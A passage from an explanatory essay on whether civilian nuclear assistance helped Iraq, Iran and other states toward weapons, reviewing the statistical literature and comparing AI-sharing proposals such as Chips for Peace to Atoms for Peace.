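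Safeguards had worked in the narrow sense that inspectors knew where the fuel was. Inspectors could detect a theft but not physically prevent one, and a government that expected war had little to fear from being caught. They had also missed smaller violations. Iraqi chemists had secretly separated about 5 grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, using the Soviet reactor and the Italian laboratories.

### Iran before the revolution

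The United States signed its nuclear agreement with Iran in March 1957. The 5-megawatt reactor in Tehran started in 1967. The research centre around it, which belonged to Tehran University, dates from 1968, according to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. The United States supplied about 5.5 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium for the core, roughly a fifth of a significant quantity. Iran joined the NPT when the treaty took effect in 1970. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force on 15 May 1974, three days before India's nuclear test.

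The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, planned 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power, and Iran set up its atomic energy organization in 1973 mainly to oversee this plan. West Germany's Kraftwerk Union began building two large reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, and France agreed to build others. Iranian officials later told inspectors that contracts with French, German, British and American organizations had been worth about $10 billion, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). One of the contracts, from 1976, was for a pilot plant to enrich uranium with lasers.

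Iran also paid to train people. In 1975 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to teach dozens of Iranian engineers in a special master's programme in nuclear engineering. Another Iranian, Ali Akbar Salehi, completed a doctorate there in 1977 and later ran Iran's atomic energy organization. He and Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a former MIT professor, negotiated much of the technical side of the 2015 nuclear agreement.

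### The break in 1979 and the search for new suppliers

The Islamic revolution of 1979 ended most of this help. Western suppliers did not fulfil their contracts, many Iranian specialists left the country, and the German builders abandoned the unfinished power station at Bushehr. Iraqi aircraft bombed it several times between 1984 and 1988.

The Tehran reactor kept running on its original American fuel after the United States cut off supply. By 1990, according to the IAEA, that fuel was so depleted that operators could run the reactor for only a few hours at a time. The agency's project schedule for 1991–92 allotted $18,850 in the first year to help convert the core. Argentina then supplied new fuel enriched to just under 20%, so the reactor stayed open with fuel that was less useful for a bomb.

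Iran had less success replacing its larger contracts. From the mid-1980s it asked organizations in Argentina, France, Germany and Spain to finish Bushehr, and sought research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union, but none of these efforts succeeded at the time. Russia agreed to complete Bushehr in 1995, and the first reactor started generating electricity in 2011. Russia supplies its fuel and takes the used fuel back.

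China was the most important exception. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tons of natural uranium compounds without reporting them. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* identifies the material used in later enrichment tests as Chinese. A Chinese organization also provided technology for a plant to turn uranium concentrate into uranium hexafluoride for enrichment. The supplier cancelled the contract in 1997, but Iran already had the blueprint and equipment test reports. Iran said it then made the parts itself.

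### The plutonium experiments in the Tehran reactor

Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists secretly used the American-supplied reactor to practise making plutonium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) reconstructs this work, largely from Iran's belated account.

In 1977 Iran imported 50 kilograms of depleted uranium dioxide, in which nearly all the uranium is uranium-238. The IAEA exempted it from safeguards the following year at Iran's request, so inspectors no longer followed it closely. Scientists in Isfahan pressed about 7 kilograms of it into pellets, and Iran later told the IAEA that this material had been lost in processing.

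The scientists put the pellets in capsules and irradiated them in the Tehran reactor, typically for two weeks, as part of a project to make medical and industrial isotopes. Chemists then dissolved 3 kilograms of the irradiated pellets and separated the plutonium in three shielded glove boxes, using the Purex process. They dismantled the boxes in 1992. Iran did not show inspectors the plutonium and the remaining 4 kilograms of pellets until November 2003.

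The experiments could not have produced a useful amount of bomb material. In a reactor of this size, two weeks of irradiation turns roughly one uranium atom in ten thousand into plutonium. A three-kilogram batch of pellets contains about 2.6 kilograms of uranium, so it would yield around a quarter of a gram of plutonium. Producing a significant quantity would take some 30,000 such batches.

Iran said it wanted to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing chemistry. That explanation is plausible, but the same experience would help a weapons programme, and Iran's concealment of the work makes an innocent purpose harder to accept. Iran also understated how long the work had lasted. It later admitted to related experiments in 1995 and 1998, according to the Electricity Forum's *Iran used plutonium longer than admitted*.

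Safeguards at the reactor had concentrated on the declared fuel. The experiments used pellets that were not recorded in the material accounts. These were irradiated among the many small samples that a research reactor handles for legitimate reasons, so an inspector could have found every fuel element in place and still missed the pellets.

### How Iran got enrichment

Centrifuges gave Iran a much faster route to a bomb, but it did not get them through civilian assistance. Iran says it decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market after failing to get fuel-cycle plants openly. In 1987 a supply network delivered centrifuge drawings, specifications and some parts. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* identifies the network as A. Q. Khan's, so the designs he had stolen from Urenco had now reached a second country.

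The early work was slow. Iran said that only three researchers worked on it between 1987 and 1993, and that centrifuges kept crashing because of poor components. The network delivered more equipment between 1994 and 1996, most of which Libya had originally ordered. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran drawings of a more advanced centrifuge to make up for the poor components.

The 1987 package also included a 15-page document on turning uranium hexafluoride into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape useful for a bomb core. Iran told inspectors that it had not asked for the document, and the inspectors found no sign that Iran had followed the instructions.

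Iran combined the civilian and black-market supplies in a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric. Between 1999 and 2002, engineers there tested centrifuges with 1.9 kilograms of the uranium hexafluoride imported in 1991, and enriched uranium to 1.2%. Iran at first blamed the missing gas on leaking valves. It also told inspectors that the centrifuge programme dated from 1997 and relied on published information, then admitted that the work had started in 1985 with foreign drawings.

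In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building a plant at Natanz for more than 50,000 centrifuges. By November 2007 it had installed 2,952 there, and its conversion plant, based on a Chinese design, had produced about 266 tons of uranium hexafluoride since 2004. China's conversion technology therefore contributed more to Iran's enrichment programme than the American reactor did.

The Tehran reactor, however, gave Iran a reason to enrich uranium to a higher level. When the reactor's Argentine fuel began to run out in 2009, Iran and several world powers discussed exchanging Iranian low-enriched uranium for new fuel. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to just under 20%, saying the reactor needed it. The reactor did need the fuel, and Iran made fuel for it. The reactor could barely make plutonium, but its need for fuel gave Iran a civilian justification for most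 of the enrichment work that remained between low-enriched and bomb-grade uranium.

It is harder to establish when Iran wanted a bomb. In 2003 the IAEA had no evidence that the undeclared activities were part of a weapons programme. It later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on weapon development until the end of 2003. The centrifuge purchases began much earlier, and in 2007 the IAEA said it could not yet determine the original purpose of parts of the programme.

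### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

The 2015 agreement limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67%, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021. By 13 June 2025 it had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium at that level, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. About 98% of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade was already done, and PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* reported that the stockpile could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if enriched further.

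On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The strikes hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan, and the unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak.

These were mostly plants that Iran had built with black-market technology or its own engineering, though the conversion plant used the Chinese design. The Tehran Research Reactor and the Russian-built power station at Bushehr were undamaged.

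The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak. Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site, where one damaged structure stood about 350 metres from the operating reactor. Unlike Osirak, which contained no fuel when Israel destroyed it, a working power reactor could spread radioactive material across the region if hit directly.

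The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) credits a June memorandum of understanding with ending the war. But in the autumn the United States and Iran were still threatening new attacks, and the association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026) described the war as ongoing. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran.

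Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. Before the 2026 war they had visited nearly all the undamaged sites at least once, but between the new attacks and early June 2026 they gained access only to Bushehr. They cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

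The IAEA has never inspected one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran is also thought to keep much of its highly enriched uranium and where satellite images have shown regular traffic.

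The strikes clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They may also have strengthened its wish for a bomb, as Braut-Hegghammer believes the Osirak raid did in Iraq. Debate about building a bomb is growing in Tehran, and Iran is considering leaving the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian still denies that Iran wants nuclear weapons. Iran's case is more worrying than Iraq's was in 1981, because Iraq still needed years of work to make bomb material, while Iran may only need to recover the uranium it already has and enrich it a little further.

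### Where civilian help mattered most

A fair way to rank the four countries is by how much harder it would have been for each to get a bomb, or come close to one, without the help that suppliers gave for civilian purposes. Dimona is the difficult case, and this ranking treats it as military help because of the secret reprocessing plant and what French officials knew.

| Rank | Country | Main contribution of civilian help | Main route to bomb material |
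|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iraq | Highly enriched reactor fuel, laboratories and training | Calutrons from declassified designs; centrifuges with German help |
| 2 | Pakistan | Trained scientists and experience with reactor fuel | Stolen centrifuge designs |
| 3 | Iran | Uranium conversion, training and a reason to enrich to 20% | Centrifuges from the Khan network |
| 4 | Israel | Some training | French-built reactor and reprocessing plant at Dimona |

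Iraq comes first because, in 1990, civilian fuel from the Soviet Union and France was its only realistic source of material for a quick bomb. Even with that fuel, its engineers might have failed to build a working device.

Pakistan ranks slightly above Iran because its civilian commission supplied much of the weapons programme's staff and designed a bomb, while Iran lost many of its specialists after the revolution. Giving more weight to materials than to people could reasonably reverse the order, since China's uranium and conversion technology directly supplied Iran's centrifuges.

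Israel ranks last of the four in how much civilian assistance contributed, but it would rank first if the Dimona reactor counted as civilian assistance, as its official description suggested. India would rank above all four without any such reclassification, because its CIRUS reactor was openly civilian aid.

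## Did civilian assistance spread nuclear weapons? The statistical evidence

Most countries that received reactors and training never tried to get nuclear weapons. Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and Iran all did, so comparing only those four cannot show how often civilian assistance leads to a weapons programme. Political scientists have therefore compared large numbers of countries statistically. Some found that assistance made weapons programmes more likely, others found no clear effect, and a few think it can hold a programme back.

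### Why recipients differ from other countries

Reverse causation complicates the statistical evidence, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. China signed its reactor agreement with the Soviet Union about three months after its leaders secretly approved a weapons programme. Anyone who knew only that China received a reactor and later built a bomb might conclude that the reactor led it to seek the bomb.

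Researchers usually deal with reverse causation by comparing assistance in one year with weapons decisions in later years. This method does not help when a government plans far ahead. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) gives the example of Sweden, which designed its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons.

A threatening neighbour can also make a country more likely to receive assistance and to want a bomb. Fuhrmann found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and many of these countries presumably had conflicts of their own.

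In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 are threatened and each have a 20% chance of starting a weapons programme, while the other 80 are safe and each have a 2% chance. Suppliers help 15 of the threatened countries and 25 of the safe ones, but their help has no effect. On average, 3.5 of the 40 recipients would start a programme (9%), compared with 2.1 of the other 60 countries (3.5%). Recipients would be 2.5 times as likely to start one only because a larger share of them were threatened.

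To correct for this, researchers compare threatened recipients with threatened countries that received nothing. But weapons programmes are too rare to support many such comparisons. Miller counts only 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events (here, weapons programmes) for each factor in an analysis, so 17 are enough to study one or two factors. Researchers have nevertheless reported more than 30 statistically significant predictors of proliferation, and some of these are probably coincidences.

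Researchers also disagree about which countries had a weapons programme. Miller uses a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, which counts a country as pursuing a weapon once it takes an important step, such as a cabinet-level decision. Way lists Yugoslavia as only exploring the idea, although its leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a weapons project in 1974.

### Agreements, sensitive assistance and IAEA aid

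*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested civilian assistance in the broadest sense. It used the same dataset as the study of suppliers' motives, which contains more than 2,000 agreements to transfer nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

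The role of threats makes sense if assistance mainly lowers the cost of a weapons programme. A country that already has trained staff and laboratories can start one more cheaply, but it has little reason to do so unless it is threatened. Fuhrmann supports the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

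An agreement is a crude measure of help, however, because some agreements led to a reactor and others to very little. In *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann (2012) separated agreements by type and found that countries with agreements on nuclear power were also more likely to pursue weapons. But Miller points out that more than 20 of the countries that signed such agreements had not begun building a power reactor by 2003.

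In the 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, blames the spread of nuclear weapons on a narrower kind of help. This sensitive assistance means help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design. Examples include French help with Israel's reprocessing plant and Soviet help with China's enrichment plant.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's 2009 article. The difference between Kroenig's and Fuhrmann's findings is important for suppliers. If only sensitive assistance matters, they can export reactors and training fairly safely as long as they withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology, but if Fuhrmann is right, training alone raises the risk.

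In a 2014 study, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined technical aid from the IAEA. According to Miller's summary, they found that countries that received aid with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes uranium mining and reactor fuel production as well as enrichment and reprocessing, so this category of aid is broader than Kroenig's and narrower than Fuhrmann's.

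Other statistical work contradicts both Fuhrmann and Kroenig. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither of them. In some of Bleek's models, countries that received civilian assistance were less likely to get nuclear weapons. Bleek did not believe assistance could have this effect and suspected something was missing from the models. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously, arguing that poorly organized programmes often cannot absorb the help they receive.

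These researchers studied much the same history but disagreed even about the direction of the effect, which suggests that their results depend heavily on how they classified a few countries.

### Power stations and the decision to seek a bomb

Miller studied power reactors and left out research reactors. Miller argues that counting all nuclear research would make the question almost circular, because every weapons programme needs some nuclear knowledge. The study is therefore a better test of the power stations countries buy today than of Atoms for Peace, which mainly exported research reactors.

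Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries began building power reactors, or inherited them at independence, without pursuing a weapon. They include Finland, Japan and Ukraine, all of which had reason to feel threatened. Of the 17 countries that did pursue weapons, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had started building a power reactor first. Another five, including France and South Africa, started building one after their weapons programmes began.

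Miller also calculated how often countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000, counting each country in each year as one observation (a country-year). Miller matched the reactors a country had in one year with its weapons decisions in the next, which is probably why the counts differ slightly from those above. The numbers of programmes in the table were calculated from Miller's percentages.

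| Power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |

Countries that were building or running a power reactor started weapons programmes about 2.5 times as often as other countries (rough 95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8). When only those running a reactor are counted, they started programmes slightly less often than countries that were not (rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.1 to 5). There were too few programmes for either difference to be reliable.

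Changing one date reverses the second comparison. Pakistan's Karachi reactor first started up in 1971, but Miller dates its operation to December 1972, eleven months after Pakistan launched its weapons programme. If the reactor counted as running from 1971, the yearly rate would be 0.34% in countries with a running reactor and 0.23% in the others.

Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialized, which would make a bomb easier to build in any case. After Miller adjusted for income and industrial capacity, countries building or running a reactor had only 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

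Miller's main models did not adjust for nuclear agreements, trained specialists or NPT membership. A power station might lead to a bomb because it brings trained specialists, and comparing only countries with the same number of specialists would hide that effect. Leaving out these adjustments made a link between power stations and weapons easier to find, but Miller still found little evidence of one. However, a study with so few events could easily miss a moderate effect, and Miller acknowledges that its statistical power is limited. The results count against a very strong link between power stations and weapons programmes, but they do not rule out a doubling of the risk.

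Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann measured the effect of nuclear agreements and Miller measured the effect of energy programmes. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Miller counts all five as pursuing weapons without an energy programme, which weakens the link between power stations and weapons. In Fuhrmann's analysis, the same countries can strengthen the link between agreements and weapons, as long as they signed before their weapons programmes began.

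### How much risk a reactor might add

A large relative effect can still mean a small yearly risk. Countries that were building or running a power reactor started four weapons programmes in 780 country-years. If reactors caused the entire gap between these countries and the others, building one would raise a country's yearly risk of starting a weapons programme by about 0.3 percentage points.

At the yearly rates in the table, a country's chance of starting a weapons programme within 30 years would rise from about 6% to 14%. Across 30 countries, roughly the number that now run power reactors, this would mean about 2.5 additional programmes. Seven of the 17 programmes since 1954 produced a weapon. At that rate, the additional programmes would produce about one more nuclear-armed state. With Miller's adjusted ratio of 1.4, the expected increase falls to 0.7 programmes and 0.3 nuclear-armed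 states.

A supplier considering one sale could reasonably consider the risk small, but one more nuclear-armed state would be a serious danger to everyone. The average risk is also a poor guide to any particular sale. If Fuhrmann is right about security threats, civilian assistance added very little risk in a country like Denmark and much more in one like Pakistan.

### How nuclear power can hold a weapons programme back

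Miller argues that nuclear power stations attract foreign attention and make their owners dependent on suppliers, which could offset the technical help the stations give a weapons programme.

To test the effect on foreign attention, Miller used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. By Miller's percentages, analysts underestimated the weapons programme's progress in 17 of the 33 assessments of countries without power reactors and overestimated it in 5. For countries that were building or running a power reactor, they underestimated progress in 4 of 27 assessments and overestimated it in 13. They were right about a third of the time in both groups. Power reactors seem to have made American analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate, though the assessments the government chose to declassify may not be typical.

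Among countries pursuing weapons, those building or running a power reactor also faced American sanctions more often, in 29% of country-years compared with 9% for the others. Miller concedes that these sanctions have not been very effective at ending weapons programmes, but thinks they may have delayed some.

Sanctions are more threatening to a country that imports its nuclear fuel. Thirty-one countries had working nuclear energy programmes when Miller wrote, but only 12 produced fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Sweden, which had started its energy programme partly to make a bomb possible, became dependent on imports without intending to. By 1963 its officials had decided that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water made more financial sense than the heavy-water reactors they had planned. The new reactors would produce plutonium less suitable for weapons, and their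 fuel would come from the United States, with American inspections. This arrangement gave the United States a means of preventing a Swedish bomb.

A nuclear industry can also lobby against the bomb. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing nuclear weapons because doing so might affect their reprocessing plans.

Miller also cites South Korea and Taiwan, which needed American supplies for their power stations. All four countries were allies or friends of the United States, so they were more likely than most to give in to American pressure. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan acquired weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. France used the same reactors to produce electricity and plutonium for bombs.

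### Yugoslavia's departing scientists

Foreign training can also lead a country to lose the scientists it needs. Hymans argues that scientists with foreign contacts can more easily get jobs abroad and criticize their government. Secret weapons work is also unattractive to them because they cannot publish it. Hymans expects this effect to be strongest in small or badly managed programmes, since countries as large as China and India have enough scientists to absorb the losses.

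Yugoslavia was a demanding test of the argument because both sides in the Cold War gave it generous help. The Soviet Union supplied a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor. The United States provided a much smaller reactor and $150,000 of equipment for extracting plutonium on an experimental scale. Norway began teaching Yugoslav scientists to reprocess fuel in 1962, and in 1966 they separated their first small quantities of plutonium.

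By 1961, six of the seven men who had run the main institutes of Yugoslavia's nuclear programme had resigned, and four had left the country. Anton Peterlin, the founding director of the institute in Ljubljana, lost a political struggle there and used his foreign contacts to find work in Germany and the United States. Ivan Supek, the founding director of the Zagreb institute, stayed in Yugoslavia and campaigned against the government's nuclear plans, using his international reputation to make himself harder to silence. Slobodan Nakićenović, who ran the national nuclear commission from day to day, left in 1964 to become the IAEA's director of safeguards.

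Tito ordered the weapons project a few weeks after India's 1974 test, but few scientists worked on it seriously. Ivo Slaus, a physicist who attended the meeting, left less than a month later for a research post at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The project lasted until 1987 and never came close to producing a bomb.

Hymans does not claim that Yugoslavia would have built a bomb without foreign help, and he considers bad management the main reason it failed. Most of the 440 scientists who trained abroad in the 1950s came home. His argument is most convincing for that decade, when the government restricted emigration and some young physicists probably could not have left without a foreign scholarship. Yugoslavia opened its borders around 1965 and halved its nuclear budget in 1966, so many who left later might have gone anyway. Pakistan also sent hundreds of young scientists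 abroad, and enough of them returned to staff a weapons programme.

Other accounts credit Yugoslavia with more nuclear progress. Miljkovic (2022) argues in *Tito's Proliferation Puzzle* that it had mastered the most sensitive technologies by the mid-1960s and dismantled its programme after ratifying the NPT in 1970, mainly because of security concerns. Potter, Miljanic and Slaus (2000) were also more worried than Hymans, and described in *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* a secret programme that continued for years after Yugoslavia joined the treaty. If Miljkovic is right, foreign assistance brought Yugoslavia closer to a bomb, and it stopped more for political reasons than for lack of scientists. But separating a little plutonium in a laboratory is still far from producing enough for a weapon.

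### Starting, completing and speeding up a programme

There is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that civilian assistance leads more countries to start weapons programmes. A moderate effect, mostly among countries that already felt threatened, would fit both Fuhrmann's findings and Miller's. It would also fit the history of India, where assistance brought an undecided government closer to a bomb.

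There is even less evidence that nuclear power helps countries complete a weapons programme. By Miller's count, 17 countries pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 9 with an energy programme, 4 got them, as did 3 of the 8 without one. North Korea is hard to classify because foreign companies briefly worked on a power station there before its first nuclear test. Counting it as having an energy programme would change the figures to 5 of 10 and 2 of 7, turning a negligible difference into a large one.

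Sensitive assistance is more likely to matter at this stage, because fissile material is usually the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Kroenig's results support this, though Bleek's do not. Wider access to technology has not made success more common. Hymans counts 17 dedicated weapons projects since the start of the nuclear age and finds that the recent ones have done much worse than the earlier ones. Unlike Miller's list of 17, Hymans's includes projects from before 1954 and leaves out tentative ones.

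The best evidence on how much time assistance saved comes from individual countries, because counts of programmes and bombs do not measure it. India probably reached its 1974 test several years sooner because of foreign help. Yugoslavia received three research reactors and training in reprocessing, but still had no realistic prospect of a bomb when Tito asked for one.

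## Proposals to trade access to AI for restraint

Several writers on AI policy have proposed a new version of Atoms for Peace. Countries that lead in AI would share its benefits, and other countries would accept limits on dangerous uses in return. This bargain is closer to the NPT of 1968 than to Eisenhower's programme, whose recipients did not have to give up nuclear weapons altogether.

### What the proposals offer

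*AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) suggested sharing peaceful AI applications, such as those in agriculture and medicine, with countries that join global controls on military AI. Roberts, a political scientist who had worked on the NPT at the State Department, wanted humans to remain responsible for decisions to kill and to be able to switch AI systems off. He expected an inspection system to take time, and he conceded that AI code had already spread too widely for a ban on possessing or transferring it to work. That weakens the offer, since a country that can get the technology anyway has little reason to accept controls in exchange.

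*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) bases its proposal on something suppliers can still withhold, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The United States and its democratic allies would lead an agreement open to most states, and members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at the forefront of capability, to prevent catastrophes. They would share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members. They would also keep high-risk systems away from non-members by controlling chip exports and protecting model weights, the trained parameters that encode what a model can do.

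Recipients could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips or weights it had received.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more political trade in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by blocking adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei called this "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'", in a passage that the physicist Max Tegmark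 quotes in *The Hopium Wars*. Under Amodei's plan, even the coalition's adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain.

Tegmark objects that the coalition would have to develop AI quickly, which would push China to do the same before anyone knows how to control systems smarter than people. He argues that both sides would then lose. He would rather have each country adopt safety standards out of self-interest and hold back AI that it cannot control. He objects to the race for a lead, and a supplier could share benefits without having a lead. But it would then have less to offer that other countries could not get elsewhere.

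Amodei developed the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety standards, refuse to use AI for repression and align their rules for approving medicines, so that AI-enabled drugs would reach patients faster. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticizes the essay for mentioning developing countries only as recipients, although many of them are especially exposed to biological and cyber attacks.

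Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask for much more restraint. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on AI substantially smarter than humans. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

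| Proposal | What it would share | With whom | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Peace, 2019 | Civilian applications | Countries that join global controls | Limits on military AI |
| Chips for Peace, 2024 | A choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Members, especially poorer ones | Safety regulation and export controls |
| Machines of Loving Grace, 2024 | The benefits of powerful AI | A widening group of countries | Support for the coalition's strategy |
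| Draft US–China agreement, 2025 | Security and AI infrastructure | Any country that joins | A halt to work towards superintelligence |
| Policy on the AI Exponential, 2026 | Chips, chipmaking equipment and economic benefits | Coalition members | Common standards and no AI-powered repression |

### Sharing for other reasons

A supplier could also share AI without asking for restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims such as stronger alliances or cooperation on safety. Suppliers can share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or money.

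These motives can conflict. Money might help a poor country grow without helping it build its own AI. Chips and expertise would make it more independent, but also harder to influence. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to coerce weaker ones, though a supplier seeking influence might want that outcome. They recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals. These resemble the early exports of medical isotopes, which did not give recipients fissile material.

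A single organization can also both offer benefits and enforce restraint. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI governance can learn from the IAEA, which does both. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write that the body that inspects for chemical weapons also supports peaceful chemistry, and they regard such help as an incentive to join. But the two jobs can work against each other. Brown and Kaplow's study linked the IAEA's own fuel-cycle aid to weapons programmes.

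In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues describe a possible "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread access to advanced systems. They compare it to the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. They expect difficulties because general-purpose AI can also be used for harm and many poorer countries lack the infrastructure and training to use it.

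### Five premises

The proposals that ask for restraint depend on the same argument, which needs all of these premises:

1. Other countries want what the supplier offers.
2. The supplier can withhold it.
3. The supplier can separate the useful part from the dangerous part.
4. Someone can check whether recipients keep their promises.
5. The supplier will cut off those that do not.

A simple model shows how the premises depend on one another. A country that cares only about gains and losses will comply if p × q × L > G. Here p is the chance that inspectors catch it breaking the rules, q is the chance that the supplier then cuts it off, L is what it would lose from the cutoff, and G is what it would gain by cheating.

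Suppose a country loses L = 100 if punished and gains G = 30 by cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheating and the supplier punishes half of the cases caught, the expected loss is 25, so the country still gains by cheating. If the supplier punishes every case caught, the expected loss rises to 50, which exceeds the gain. But if the country can replace 80% of what it loses, L falls to 20, and even certain detection and punishment would not deter it.

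*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers in this field commonly point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts and examples of approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The review included only works that use nuclear history to give advice on AI, so it cannot show whether comparisons with aviation or medicines would give better advice.

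### Demand and the power to withhold

Many countries accepted American inspection to get research reactors, but India refused inspection of its CIRUS reactor, and Brazil found another supplier when the United States turned it down.

Access to ordinary AI models may be a weaker inducement than reactors were. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Poorer countries are more likely to lack computing hardware and reliable internet access, and some governments want to develop AI themselves. Helping them do so would be an attractive offer, but the supplier would give up much of its control.

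Suppliers can withhold advanced chips more easily than models. O'Keefe reports that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. The United States had no comparable control over the supply of reactors by the mid-1970s.

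AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes that chips can play the role of uranium and plutonium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, Chinese companies have strong reasons to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Openly released models may also be good enough for most purposes. These points suggest that control over chips will lose value with time, but they do not show that it is worthless now. O'Keefe accepts that the plan would be much weaker if China built its own independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement.

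### What a supplier can take back

The form of the offer affects how much a supplier can withdraw later. In hosted access, the model runs on the supplier's computers and users reach it over the internet. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, recommends hosted access because the supplier can monitor use, filter answers, and slow or end the service at any time.

| What the supplier shares | Closest nuclear counterpart | What it can take back | What it can see of the use |
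|---|---|---|---|
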